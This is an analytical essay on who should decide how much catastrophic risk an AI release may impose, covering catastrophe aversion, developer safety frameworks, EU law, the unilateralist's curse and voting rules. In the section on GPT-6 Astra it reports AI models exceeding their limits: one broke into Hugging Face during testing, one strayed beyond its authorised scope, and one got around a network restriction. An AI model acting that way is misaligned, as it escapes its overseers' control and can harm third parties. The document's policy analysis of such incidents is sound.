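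The usual way to spread the losses from a catastrophe is to share them with people outside the danger zone. Richard Zeckhauser opens *The Economics of Catastrophes* with the 1995 Kobe earthquake, which caused about $30 billion in property damage and killed more than 5,000 people. He expected Japan to bear most of the property loss itself, because it spread little of its risk abroad. Foreign insurers could in principle have covered more of it, since an earthquake in Japan leaves them unharmed. Losses from a catastrophe that strikes everyone cannot be spread this way, because there are no unharmed outsiders to share them.

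Legal liability requires a defendant who can pay, a claimant who can collect and a court to enforce the judgment. A developer with $100 billion in assets that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay for only 1% of it. The threat of a lawsuit will therefore make the developer consider only a small part of the danger, and if nobody survives there will be no lawsuit. A government could instead charge the developer in advance for the expected harm. The fee might restore the developer's reasons to be careful, but it would not compensate anyone if the catastrophe still happened.

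The remaining possibility is to compensate people before the release, while they are alive to spend the money. People already accept higher wages for dangerous jobs. However, at the value of life American agencies use, compensating for a 1% risk of death would take $100,000 per person, and no developer could pay everyone that much. A developer could promise people a share of the gains from success, but in the four-party example no such promise would be enough for the public.

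People who cannot share a loss or be compensated for it can still pay together to prevent it, but each may hope the others will pay. In an experiment by Manfred Milinski and others, groups of six players had ten rounds to raise €120, and each player started with €40. If a group failed, its members faced a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. If everyone had given €2 a round, each player would have kept €20 for certain, compared with an expected €4 if no one had given anything. Only five of the ten groups raised the money. In later versions, groups whose members could talk to each other did far better.

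### Is a shared disaster worse than separate deaths?

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of dying. In one case their risks are independent, and in the other a single event kills all of them or none.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of deaths | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0.004% | 99% |
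| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | 1% |

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines one risk as more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first has a wider spread of possible death tolls. Someone who prefers the independent risks is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the shared risk is catastrophe accepting, and someone who counts only expected deaths is neutral. A planner who adds up everyone's utilities is neutral, and so is a person who cares only about her own survival, because her chance of death is 1% either way.

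Common practice gives no clear answer on whether people should share a risk or split it. The president and vice president of the United States do not fly together, because the country needs one of them to survive. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice to a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. If they fly separately, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die, and otherwise they all live. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but flying together almost removes the prospect of bereavement. Extinction would leave no one to grieve, which favors sharing the risk, but also no one to take over, which favors splitting it.

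Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2015), in *Choice under aggregate uncertainty*, show how a planner can be averse to catastrophe without breaking the rules of expected utility. The planner averages everyone's utility in each possible outcome, applies a function to that average, and then takes the expectation. If the function is a straight line, the planner is neutral. If it flattens as the average rises, she dislikes outcomes in which everyone does badly together. With a square root as the function, and utilities of 1 for life and 0 for death, the shared risk in the table is as bad to her as 19.9 certain deaths, while the independent risks are as bad as about ten. She would therefore accept nearly twice as many expected deaths to avoid the chance of losing everyone. Al-Najjar and Pomatto consider both this attitude and neutrality rational.

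Such a planner will also hedge. Suppose a new treatment has an 80% chance of curing everyone who takes it (utility 1) and a 20% chance of failing them all (utility 0), while the old treatment gives a certain utility of 0.7. Every patient would choose the new treatment, and so would a neutral planner, but the square-root planner would give it to only 58% of them. A developer hedges in a similar way by limiting access to a new system, but this works only if the harm stays with the users. If a failure among the 58% with access can kill the other 42%, limiting access does not protect them.

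### Equity and the size of the disaster

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risk fairly. In the simplest case, there are two people and one expected death. If one person is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. Giving each an independent 50% chance of dying is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. When risks are independent and the expected number of deaths is fixed, the more equal the individual chances are, the more the number of deaths varies. For the 1,000 people in the table, a planner who cared only about avoiding large disasters would prefer to select ten people for certain death. Rheinberger and Treich note that later work relaxed the independence assumption.

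Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, rejects extra aversion to catastrophe when everyone shares the same fate. He argues that if all members of a population will be as well off as each other in every outcome, the population is like one person taking a risk. A planner should then follow their shared expected utility, since a more cautious choice would override their preferences without preventing any inequality. He suspects that avoiding catastrophe appeals to people because they imagine a disaster in one generation endangering the next. That worry does not arise in his framework, because the population already includes everyone relevant, including future generations.

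The criterion Fleurbaey defends replaces each outcome with the level of utility that would be just as good for society if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. If inequality counts as bad, the criterion favours a shared disaster over independent risks. If we again use a square root, this time on each person's utility before averaging, the independent risks score about 0.98 and the shared risk 0.99. The planner would accept a shared risk of nearly 2% to avoid independent risks of 1%, because independent risks leave some people dead while others live.

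This argument is persuasive for a closed group whose members agree about the risk. It is less useful for a release, where no single planner decides, as one does in Growiec and Prettner, and the parties may not share a preference. It also assumes a fixed population, but extinction would prevent future people from existing. If the death of everyone is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, the best reason is the loss of all later generations, which should be included in the description of the outcome. Adding a further penalty for the spread of deaths could count that loss twice.

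An evolutionary argument suggests why people might dislike shared risks anyway. Arthur Robson made it in 1996 and later developed it with Larry Samuelson. Suppose each animal of one type has either one or four surviving offspring, with equal probability. If their luck is independent, a large population grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation. If they all share the same luck, the population grows by an average factor of only 2 in the long run, because a good generation and a bad one together multiply it by 4 × 1 = 4. A rival type that always has 2.2 offspring on average would overtake the first type when luck is shared but fall behind when it is independent. Natural selection should therefore favour greater caution about shared risks.

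A risk of total extinction is the extreme case. If each person independently faces a 1% risk of death in every generation, the population's growth slows by 1%. If everyone shares the same 1% risk, there is an even chance of extinction after 69 generations, and extinction is eventually certain. Al-Najjar and Pomatto cite Robson's work as a possible explanation for why people treat the two kinds of risk differently. But explaining where these attitudes came from does not justify them, and the argument concerns risks that recur over many generations, so it gives no direct reason to penalise a danger that arises once.

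### What people choose in experiments

If evolution made people averse to shared disasters, most experiments have not detected that aversion. Of the 19 sets of results that Rheinberger and Treich list for choices about lives, 13 suggest catastrophe acceptance, three suggest aversion and three are mixed.

The best-known problem, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly leave 400 dead, while the other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the question described deaths, 78% of respondents chose the gamble. When it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When James Druckman later described the outcomes in terms of both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain option. Preferences that depend this much on wording are a poor basis for policy.

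Other study designs give more consistent results. Paul Slovic and others asked several hundred students whether to reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although the other choice implied a 10% reduction in expected deaths. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought so, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

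Fairness explains some of these choices. In a study by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, a public health officer has too little serum for 100 islanders. Giving everyone a low dose leaves each with a 10% risk of death. Giving islanders in the north a double dose and those in the south none leaves them with risks of 5% and 15% respectively. Both plans have ten expected deaths, but the number of deaths varies slightly more under the equal plan. All but one of the 53 participants chose the equal plan. Across the study, people's choices matched their judgements of which option was fairer almost perfectly, so the choices may be weak evidence of their attitude to catastrophe.

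The exceptions also have plausible explanations. Twenty-two senior French officials were strongly catastrophe averse, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their duties. In another study, people were averse to nuclear accidents, which arouse unusual dread. In an earlier study, 100 of 118 people approved of sacrificing one person to save 99 others from a 1% risk each, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the gamble.

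Rheinberger's own study of road accidents estimated that an accident with d deaths counts as d^0.84 separate deaths, so that 100 deaths together count as about 48 separate ones. In the example of 1,000 people, this would make the independent risks about twice as bad as the shared one. But the study covered only one to six deaths a year, which is too few to justify trusting the formula at 1,000, let alone at eight billion. Most of the other experiments also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all of them were hypothetical. People may also lose their feeling for numbers as the numbers grow, which would make them accept catastrophes they had not really imagined.

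Experiments with real money avoid the problem of hypothetical choices, but they measure something slightly different. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2025) gave 91 participants €20 each and a 5% risk of losing it. On average, participants would pay €2.21 to remove the risk if each faced a separate draw, and €1.92 if one draw decided for everybody. The expected loss was €1 in both cases. The difference is small, and the reported test has 99 degrees of freedom where a sample of 91 would give 90, so the result needs repeating. It agrees with an earlier study in which people paid more to insure against independent losses. People seem to mind a loss less when others share it, but this concerns their feelings about their own loss and does not show that society should worry less about a disaster that ruins everyone.

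Some regulators take the opposite view from most survey participants. Several European countries set a limit that requires accidents to be rarer the more people they could kill. If the limit has a slope of 2, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical foundation. The surveys don't provide that foundation, but they also aren't evidence that the public would welcome a gamble with everyone's life.

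### Many small decisions and one large one

AI developers already make some choices whose risks do average out. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, discusses these choices as the moral proxy problem. An AI agent may act as a proxy for the individual user, or for the developer or regulator who oversees all its decisions together. The right degree of caution can depend on which of them it represents.

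Suppose an agent must choose between a certain gain of $40 for its user and an even chance of $100 or nothing. A cautious user may want the $40. But if the agent makes 10,000 such choices for different users, and the gambles are independent, taking every gamble yields about $500,000, with a standard deviation of only $5,000, while taking the safe option every time yields $400,000. For the developer, the gambles are almost certain to produce more in total, even though about half of the users will get nothing. Al-Najjar and Pomatto prove a general version of this result. If each person's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the risks are independent, the probability that the average utility of 10,000 people differs from its expected value by more than 0.02 is less than one in a thousand.

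The calculation changes if the agents share a flaw. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and then the 10,000 gambles become a single coin toss for $1 million or nothing. Al-Najjar and Pomatto show that a larger population removes the independent part of the risk but not the shared part.

Although profits from one product can pay for losses on another, averaging over many releases instead of many users does not work for catastrophes that end everything, because no later success can make up for them. If each of 100 releases carries an independent 1% chance of such a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is about 37%.

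## Decision by the developer alone

If nobody can insure against a shared catastrophe or compensate its victims, somebody has to decide how much risk everyone will bear. At present this is usually the developer, which sets the level of risk it considers acceptable, tests its own system and judges whether the system meets that standard. The largest developers have published their procedures, and governments have begun to write parts of them into law.

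### How three developers decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines two levels of capability for each. A model at the High level would make existing dangers significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

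Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, which decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical level or needs deeper study. If it has reached the High level, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development.

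Anthropic relies less on a separate review of each release. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. The report describes the dangers and safeguards and explains whether the benefits to the world justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally hear about it afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' systems already pose.

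Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. The company tests whether its models are getting close to these levels. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

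Investors have no formal role in these procedures. They can put pressure on a company through its directors and by deciding whether to fund it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both placed some oversight outside investors' control. The committee that oversees releases at OpenAI belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Members of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company.

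OpenAI may ask independent experts for tests or opinions when it thinks a release warrants them. Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer sees almost the whole report and publishes an assessment, but cannot block a release. Neither company gives users or the public a role in the decision.

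### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a limit on what a system can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Risk thresholds, which include the acceptance thresholds in the four-party example, limit the chance of harm. A system can exceed a capability threshold and still pose little risk, because the risk also depends on who uses the system and how well its safeguards work.

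Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model to cause a catastrophe, and anyone who gets past the safeguards has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the safeguards stop 99% of them, the yearly probability of catastrophe is about

200 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.2%.

If the safeguards stop only 90%, the risk is about 2%. The model has the same capabilities in both cases. The public in the four-party example has an acceptance threshold of 0.75%, so it would accept the first risk and reject the second.

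Developers mainly use capability thresholds because they can test what a model does, whereas nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a catastrophe or how many would succeed. But a capability threshold shows only when a model needs safeguards, so somebody must still decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't give an acceptable probability of such harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally omit how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so commit the company to little.

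Anthropic gives no figure either, although it weighs risks against benefits, which is closer to the expected utility comparison behind an acceptance threshold. In both companies, the managers' own attitude to risk affects what they count as "sufficient" or "justified", and outsiders cannot tell from the published rules how cautious the managers are.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter requires a developer to identify the severe risks its model could create, which the Act calls systemic risks, and to go ahead only if it determines that they are acceptable.

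The developer writes its own acceptance criteria. For each risk, it normally has to define tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also has to leave a safety margin and justify its choices. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company complies and illustrates how much freedom developers have. Its second and third tiers for cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. For harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, OpenAI has not yet settled on an approach and expects to rely largely on monitoring after release. The document does cover smaller disasters, including any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore has to consider more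 kinds of harm, but it still chooses what probability of each to accept.

Regulators have more power after a release than before it. Developers that follow the Code give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, but no developer needs the Commission's permission to release a model. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, but withdrawal would not undo a catastrophe that had already happened.

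### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its framework to a hard case in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. During testing a few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

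The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the 2025 version specified none. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework and would require new monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing those runs need. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for the release. The release began two days later. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations received the model first, and wider access followed in stages.

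Restricting access lowers the risk by reducing the number of potential attackers, just as lowering the number of people in the example from 200 would. However, the procedure is open to criticism. In the less than four weeks between the first warning and the release, OpenAI tested the model, specified the missing safeguards and decided that they were good enough. It may have been right each time, but its rules did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

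Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI wrote in November that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It had also stopped training its most capable models after one of them got around a network restriction on 20 September. That halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

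A developer with full discretion will therefore sometimes withhold a product it wants to sell. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had lowered the probability of disaster it would accept, or because it had kept the same limit and found the model more dangerous than its predecessor. If the limit was the same, a future model could pass the tests and still be as risky as GPT-6 Astra was.

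OpenAI has since given more outsiders access to its models and safeguards. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study them from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at about the same time, and that the state's attorney general accused it of putting growth ahead of safety.

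The agreements have limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo, whose team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. One researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Even with better access, the assessors could only improve OpenAI's estimate of the risk, because they have no authority over how much risk it accepts.

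### When several developers can release

When several developers each decide for themselves, a dangerous release by any one of them exposes everyone. Suppose five developers agree that a release carries an 8% chance of catastrophe, but the highest chance they would accept is 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. Four refuse and the fifth goes ahead, so the staff and users of the other four face the same 8% risk. The effective threshold for everyone is the highest of the five, and a sixth developer could raise it but not lower it.

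Differences in belief have the same effect. Suppose all five developers would accept a risk of up to 5%, but they estimate the risk at 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%. The most optimistic developer releases the system, although the average estimate is 8%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this second problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore go ahead if even one person overestimates its value by enough. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overvalued the item.

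If each of n developers has an independent probability ε of wrongly judging a dangerous release safe, the probability that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For five developers with a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

One remedy is for each developer to allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting. Suppose a release would do a net harm of 1 on some scale, and developers' estimates of its net benefit are spread around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.78. Each developer then has a 10% chance of a positive estimate. The last column of the table gives the minimum estimate each developer would have to require to keep the group's chance of a harmful release at 10%.

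| Number of developers | Chance of a harmful release if any positive estimate is enough | Estimate each must require to keep the chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.80 |

The higher bar would prevent few good releases. If the system's true net benefit were 1, each of the five developers would have a 70% chance of estimating it above 0.59, and the chance that at least one of them released it would be 99.8%.

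Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest that the members of the group could share their evidence before anyone acts, or defer to a collective decision. If the five developers shared their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to about 0.2%.

These figures depend on the developers making independent mistakes, but in reality they use similar methods and tests. If they all made the same mistake at the same time, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% however many there were, and averaging their estimates would not reduce it. For five real developers with this error rate, the chance is probably between 10% and 41%.

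Better estimates also don't remove differences in risk attitude. A developer that would accept a 10% risk will still release after learning from the others that the true figure is 8%. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that group members share aims and differ only in their estimates, so sharing evidence solves the problem they describe more completely than the one AI developers face.

### Counting only the added risk

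A developer whose competitors have released similar systems may ask only how much danger its system would add, which developers call marginal risk. Anthropic used to apply an absolute standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time.

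Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. It therefore commits to delay in only two situations, though it says it may also pause in others. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions.

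OpenAI's framework contains a related exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Developers can each be right about how much risk they add and still together impose far more than any of them would accept alone. Suppose five developers have similar systems, an attacker needs only one of them, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% whether one system is available or all five are. Each developer, deciding alone, would accept at most 1%. But once the others have released, each can say that its own system adds no risk, because withdrawing it would leave the chance at 5%, so all five systems stay on the market. A single developer can start this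 process by releasing first, either because it tolerates more risk or because it expects the others to release anyway.

Independent risks add up across systems. If each of the five systems has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each developer accepts any risk up to 1%, all five will be released, and the chance of at least one catastrophe will be 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Relaxing safeguards to match a careless competitor can also undo the benefit of the competitor's later improvements. In the earlier example, safeguards that stopped 99% of attackers kept the yearly risk at 0.2%. If a competitor's safeguards stop only 90%, attackers will use its model and the risk will be 2% whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI could then let its own safeguards fall to 91% without making much difference to the risk. But if the competitor later improved to 99%, attackers would move to OpenAI's model, and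 the risk would fall only to 1.8% until OpenAI restored its safeguards, as its conditions would then require.

Anthropic has added some protection against abuse of such reasoning. If the overall risk from AI is high and Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on competitors' systems, it must publish a comparison of its models with theirs. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the added risk is small. These rules make the argument easier to check but do not limit the total risk.

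Whether a developer should hold back a release depends partly on how its competitors would respond. If they would carry on at the same pace, the developer might achieve little by pausing and lose its influence over the field. If the developer's releases push competitors to move faster, each release adds more danger than a comparison of existing systems would suggest.

Binding all developers to the same limits would avoid much of the problem, and OpenAI has proposed something of this kind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, they also think society should decide how far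 AI may surpass human intelligence. They argue that common standards would keep careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage, but they don't specify who would enforce them.

The proposal relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The limits would be capability thresholds, so somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable at each one.

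### The case for developer discretion

A developer can act much faster than a body that represents all the parties. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, and according to IT之家, the company has built a system that can stop a model's output in its research clusters within 35 seconds of an order. This speed is a good reason to let a developer stop a system without asking anyone, but a weaker reason to let it release one alone, since a release can usually wait for a second opinion.

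However, waiting also delays the system's benefits. If an AI halved the yearly death rate of 1%, as in Jones's model, each year without it would mean 40 million more deaths among eight billion people, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.5% risk of extinction. If lives were all that mattered, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered that risk by more than half a percentage point. No model on the market has come close to halving the death rate. For a system that saved 10,000 lives a year, a year's delay would, by the same calculation, be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 800,000.

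The developer also has an incentive to release too early, because it pays for any delay while the public shares the danger of a release. OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks.

The developer's expertise is probably the best argument for letting it decide alone. It has the training records and test results, and it can study a model for months before anyone else sees it. It can still be wrong, as OpenAI was about the model that broke into Hugging Face, and it may not keep enough people working on risk assessment. Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) discusses a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, which the company disputes. But outsiders with less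 information would probably make more mistakes.

But this expertise is about how likely a catastrophe is, and the decision to release also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. An engineer may know that the risk is 3% rather than 1% and still not know whether the public should bear it.

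## Veto and majority vote

The parties could vote on the release instead of leaving the decision to the developer. In the simplest kind of vote, each party says whether it accepts the release, without having to state a threshold or give reasons. If the release needs a set number of acceptances, the thresholds from the four-party example determine the highest probability of catastrophe at which it can go ahead.

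| Acceptances needed | Highest permitted risk | Party whose threshold sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 52.6% | Investors |
| Two | 23.1% | Developers |
| Three | 5.3% | Users |
| Four | 0.75% | The public |

Requiring only one of the four parties to accept the risk is like letting any willing developer release the system. Requiring all four to accept gives each party a veto. Requiring a majority of three permits seven times as much risk as a veto does, and at a risk of 3% it allows release over the public's objection.

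### Who counts as a voter

Giving each party one vote means that a few thousand developers have the same weight as billions of members of the public. It also gives power to whoever decides what counts as a party. If the organisers treated venture funds and pension funds as separate parties, there would be five votes, three would still be a majority, and the limit would rise from 5.3% to 23.1% without anybody changing their mind. Splitting a party makes no difference under a veto, because a second party with the same threshold adds no new objection.

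Counting by person can give a very different result. Suppose a society of 10,000 people has 10 developers, 190 investors, 3,800 users and 6,000 others. The 6,000 others refuse any risk above 0.75%, so a simple majority permits no more risk than a veto. If 2,000 of them started using the system and took on the other users' attitude to risk, the limit would rise to 5.3%. But starting to use a system doesn't make anyone more willing to accept risk, so a count by person should use each person's own threshold and not a typical figure for their group.

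Equal votes may also be unfair if some people have more to lose. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory to AI development and questions whether a rule should ignore who the voters are when a system affects them to different degrees. The alternative is to weight votes by exposure to harm. In the four-party example, everyone loses the same amount in a catastrophe, so all votes have the same weight and the limit is still 0.75%.

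Other measures of exposure would give other results. If voting weight depended on remaining years of life, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would have four times the weight of a 70-year-old with 15. If it depended on money, and investors owned most of the wealth at risk, they could approve a release on their own at any risk up to 52.6%. Money is an unsuitable measure for a disaster that could kill everyone, since a poor person would lose as many years of life as a rich person of the same age.

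### The median threshold

People could vote on a standing limit that applies to every release, instead of voting on one release. Someone with a threshold of 3% would most like a limit of 3%. A lower limit would block releases she wants, and a higher one would permit releases she opposes. The further the limit is from her threshold in either direction, the less she likes it.

When everyone's preferences have this shape, the median threshold beats any other proposal in a majority vote (the median voter theorem). Suppose five voters have thresholds of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. Only the two most cautious voters would support lowering the threshold from the median of 3% to 2%, and only the two boldest would support raising it to 5%.

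The median also gives people little reason to lie. If the voter with a threshold of 10% claims to accept 100%, the median stays at 3%, whereas the average of the five answers rises from 4.2% to 22.2%. The most cautious voter also cannot lower the median by claiming a threshold of zero. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures for setting numerical limits on AI systems because they reduce the influence of outliers and strategic voting.

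The four-party example has an even number of votes, so it has no single median. Any limit between 5.3% and 23.1% divides the parties two against two, so the outcome depends on the default. If three parties must agree to permit a release, the limit is 5.3%, but if three must agree to block one, it is 23.1%.

Bachmann and colleagues propose that people agree on measures and limits at the start of development. They may need to make a second collective decision at the end, because it can be unclear whether the finished system meets the limit. Setting the limit first prevents anyone from relaxing it to suit a product that is ready to sell. It also separates people's tolerance for risk from their estimates of it. A vote on a single release would mix the two, as a poll does.

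The theorem depends on the options forming a single scale, but release decisions often involve more than one. Suppose three parties choose between a full release, a staged release and no release. Investors want a full release, but would rather have none than pay for a staged one. Users prefer staged to full and full to none. The public prefers none to staged and staged to full. Majorities then prefer full to none, none to staged, and staged to full. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

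### What a veto protects

A veto favours the default, whatever it is. If the default is no release, the public can block any release with a risk above 0.75%. If the system is already on the market and all four parties must agree to withdraw it, the investors can keep it there at any risk up to 52.6%.

Not releasing the system may also be dangerous. Suppose that without it there is a 2% chance of another disaster that would reduce living standards from 100 to 10, and that a successful release would remove this danger. The public's threshold would then be 2.7% instead of 0.75%. Voters who assume that not releasing is perfectly safe will therefore refuse systems that would leave them better off.

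Adding veto holders makes agreement harder, even if each is reasonable. If every party has an independent 10% chance of refusing a good release, four parties all accept it 66% of the time, 20 parties 12% of the time and 50 parties 0.5% of the time. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If every person on Earth had a veto, any one of eight billion people could stop a release.

The holder of a veto can also agree to a release in exchange for compensation. Suppose there are as many investors as members of the public, and the risk is 0.8%. The public would refuse if success raised its living standard to 200 but accept if it raised it to 223, and the investors would be willing to pay the difference. At 0.9% the public would need 315, which is more than the investors would fund. Such bargaining would raise the veto limit from 0.75% to just under 0.9% and leave both sides better off.

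A veto also gives a group a reason to refuse a release it wants, because it may be paid to agree. At a risk of 0.5%, the public gains from the release without any payment. But the investors gain much more, and after a success they would give up as much as 99 of their 200 to have it go ahead. The public can therefore hold out for an offer. If the users, equal in number, do the same and each group demands 60, the total of 120 is more than the investors will give up, so the release does not happen and everyone stays at 100. An observer could not easily tell whether a group was holding out for payment or feared a catastrophe.

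Majority rule weakens such threats, because the investors can look for another partner. When all four parties want the release, no single one can stop it. At 3%, however, the users supply the third vote and could charge for it, while the public bears the risk and gets nothing.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Majority voting gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. At a risk of 5%, release is worth as much to the users as a guaranteed living standard of 102.6, only slightly better than their present 100. To the public, it is equivalent to a guaranteed fall to 43.7. In a majority vote among three parties, the users' mild approval outweighs the public's strong objection. A veto has the opposite fault, because it would let a party that stood to lose almost nothing block a release that doubled everyone else's income.

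One response is to let people show how much they care by spending something. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, design such a system for AI agents already in use. Supporters and opponents of an agent contribute units of a special currency. The strength of each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

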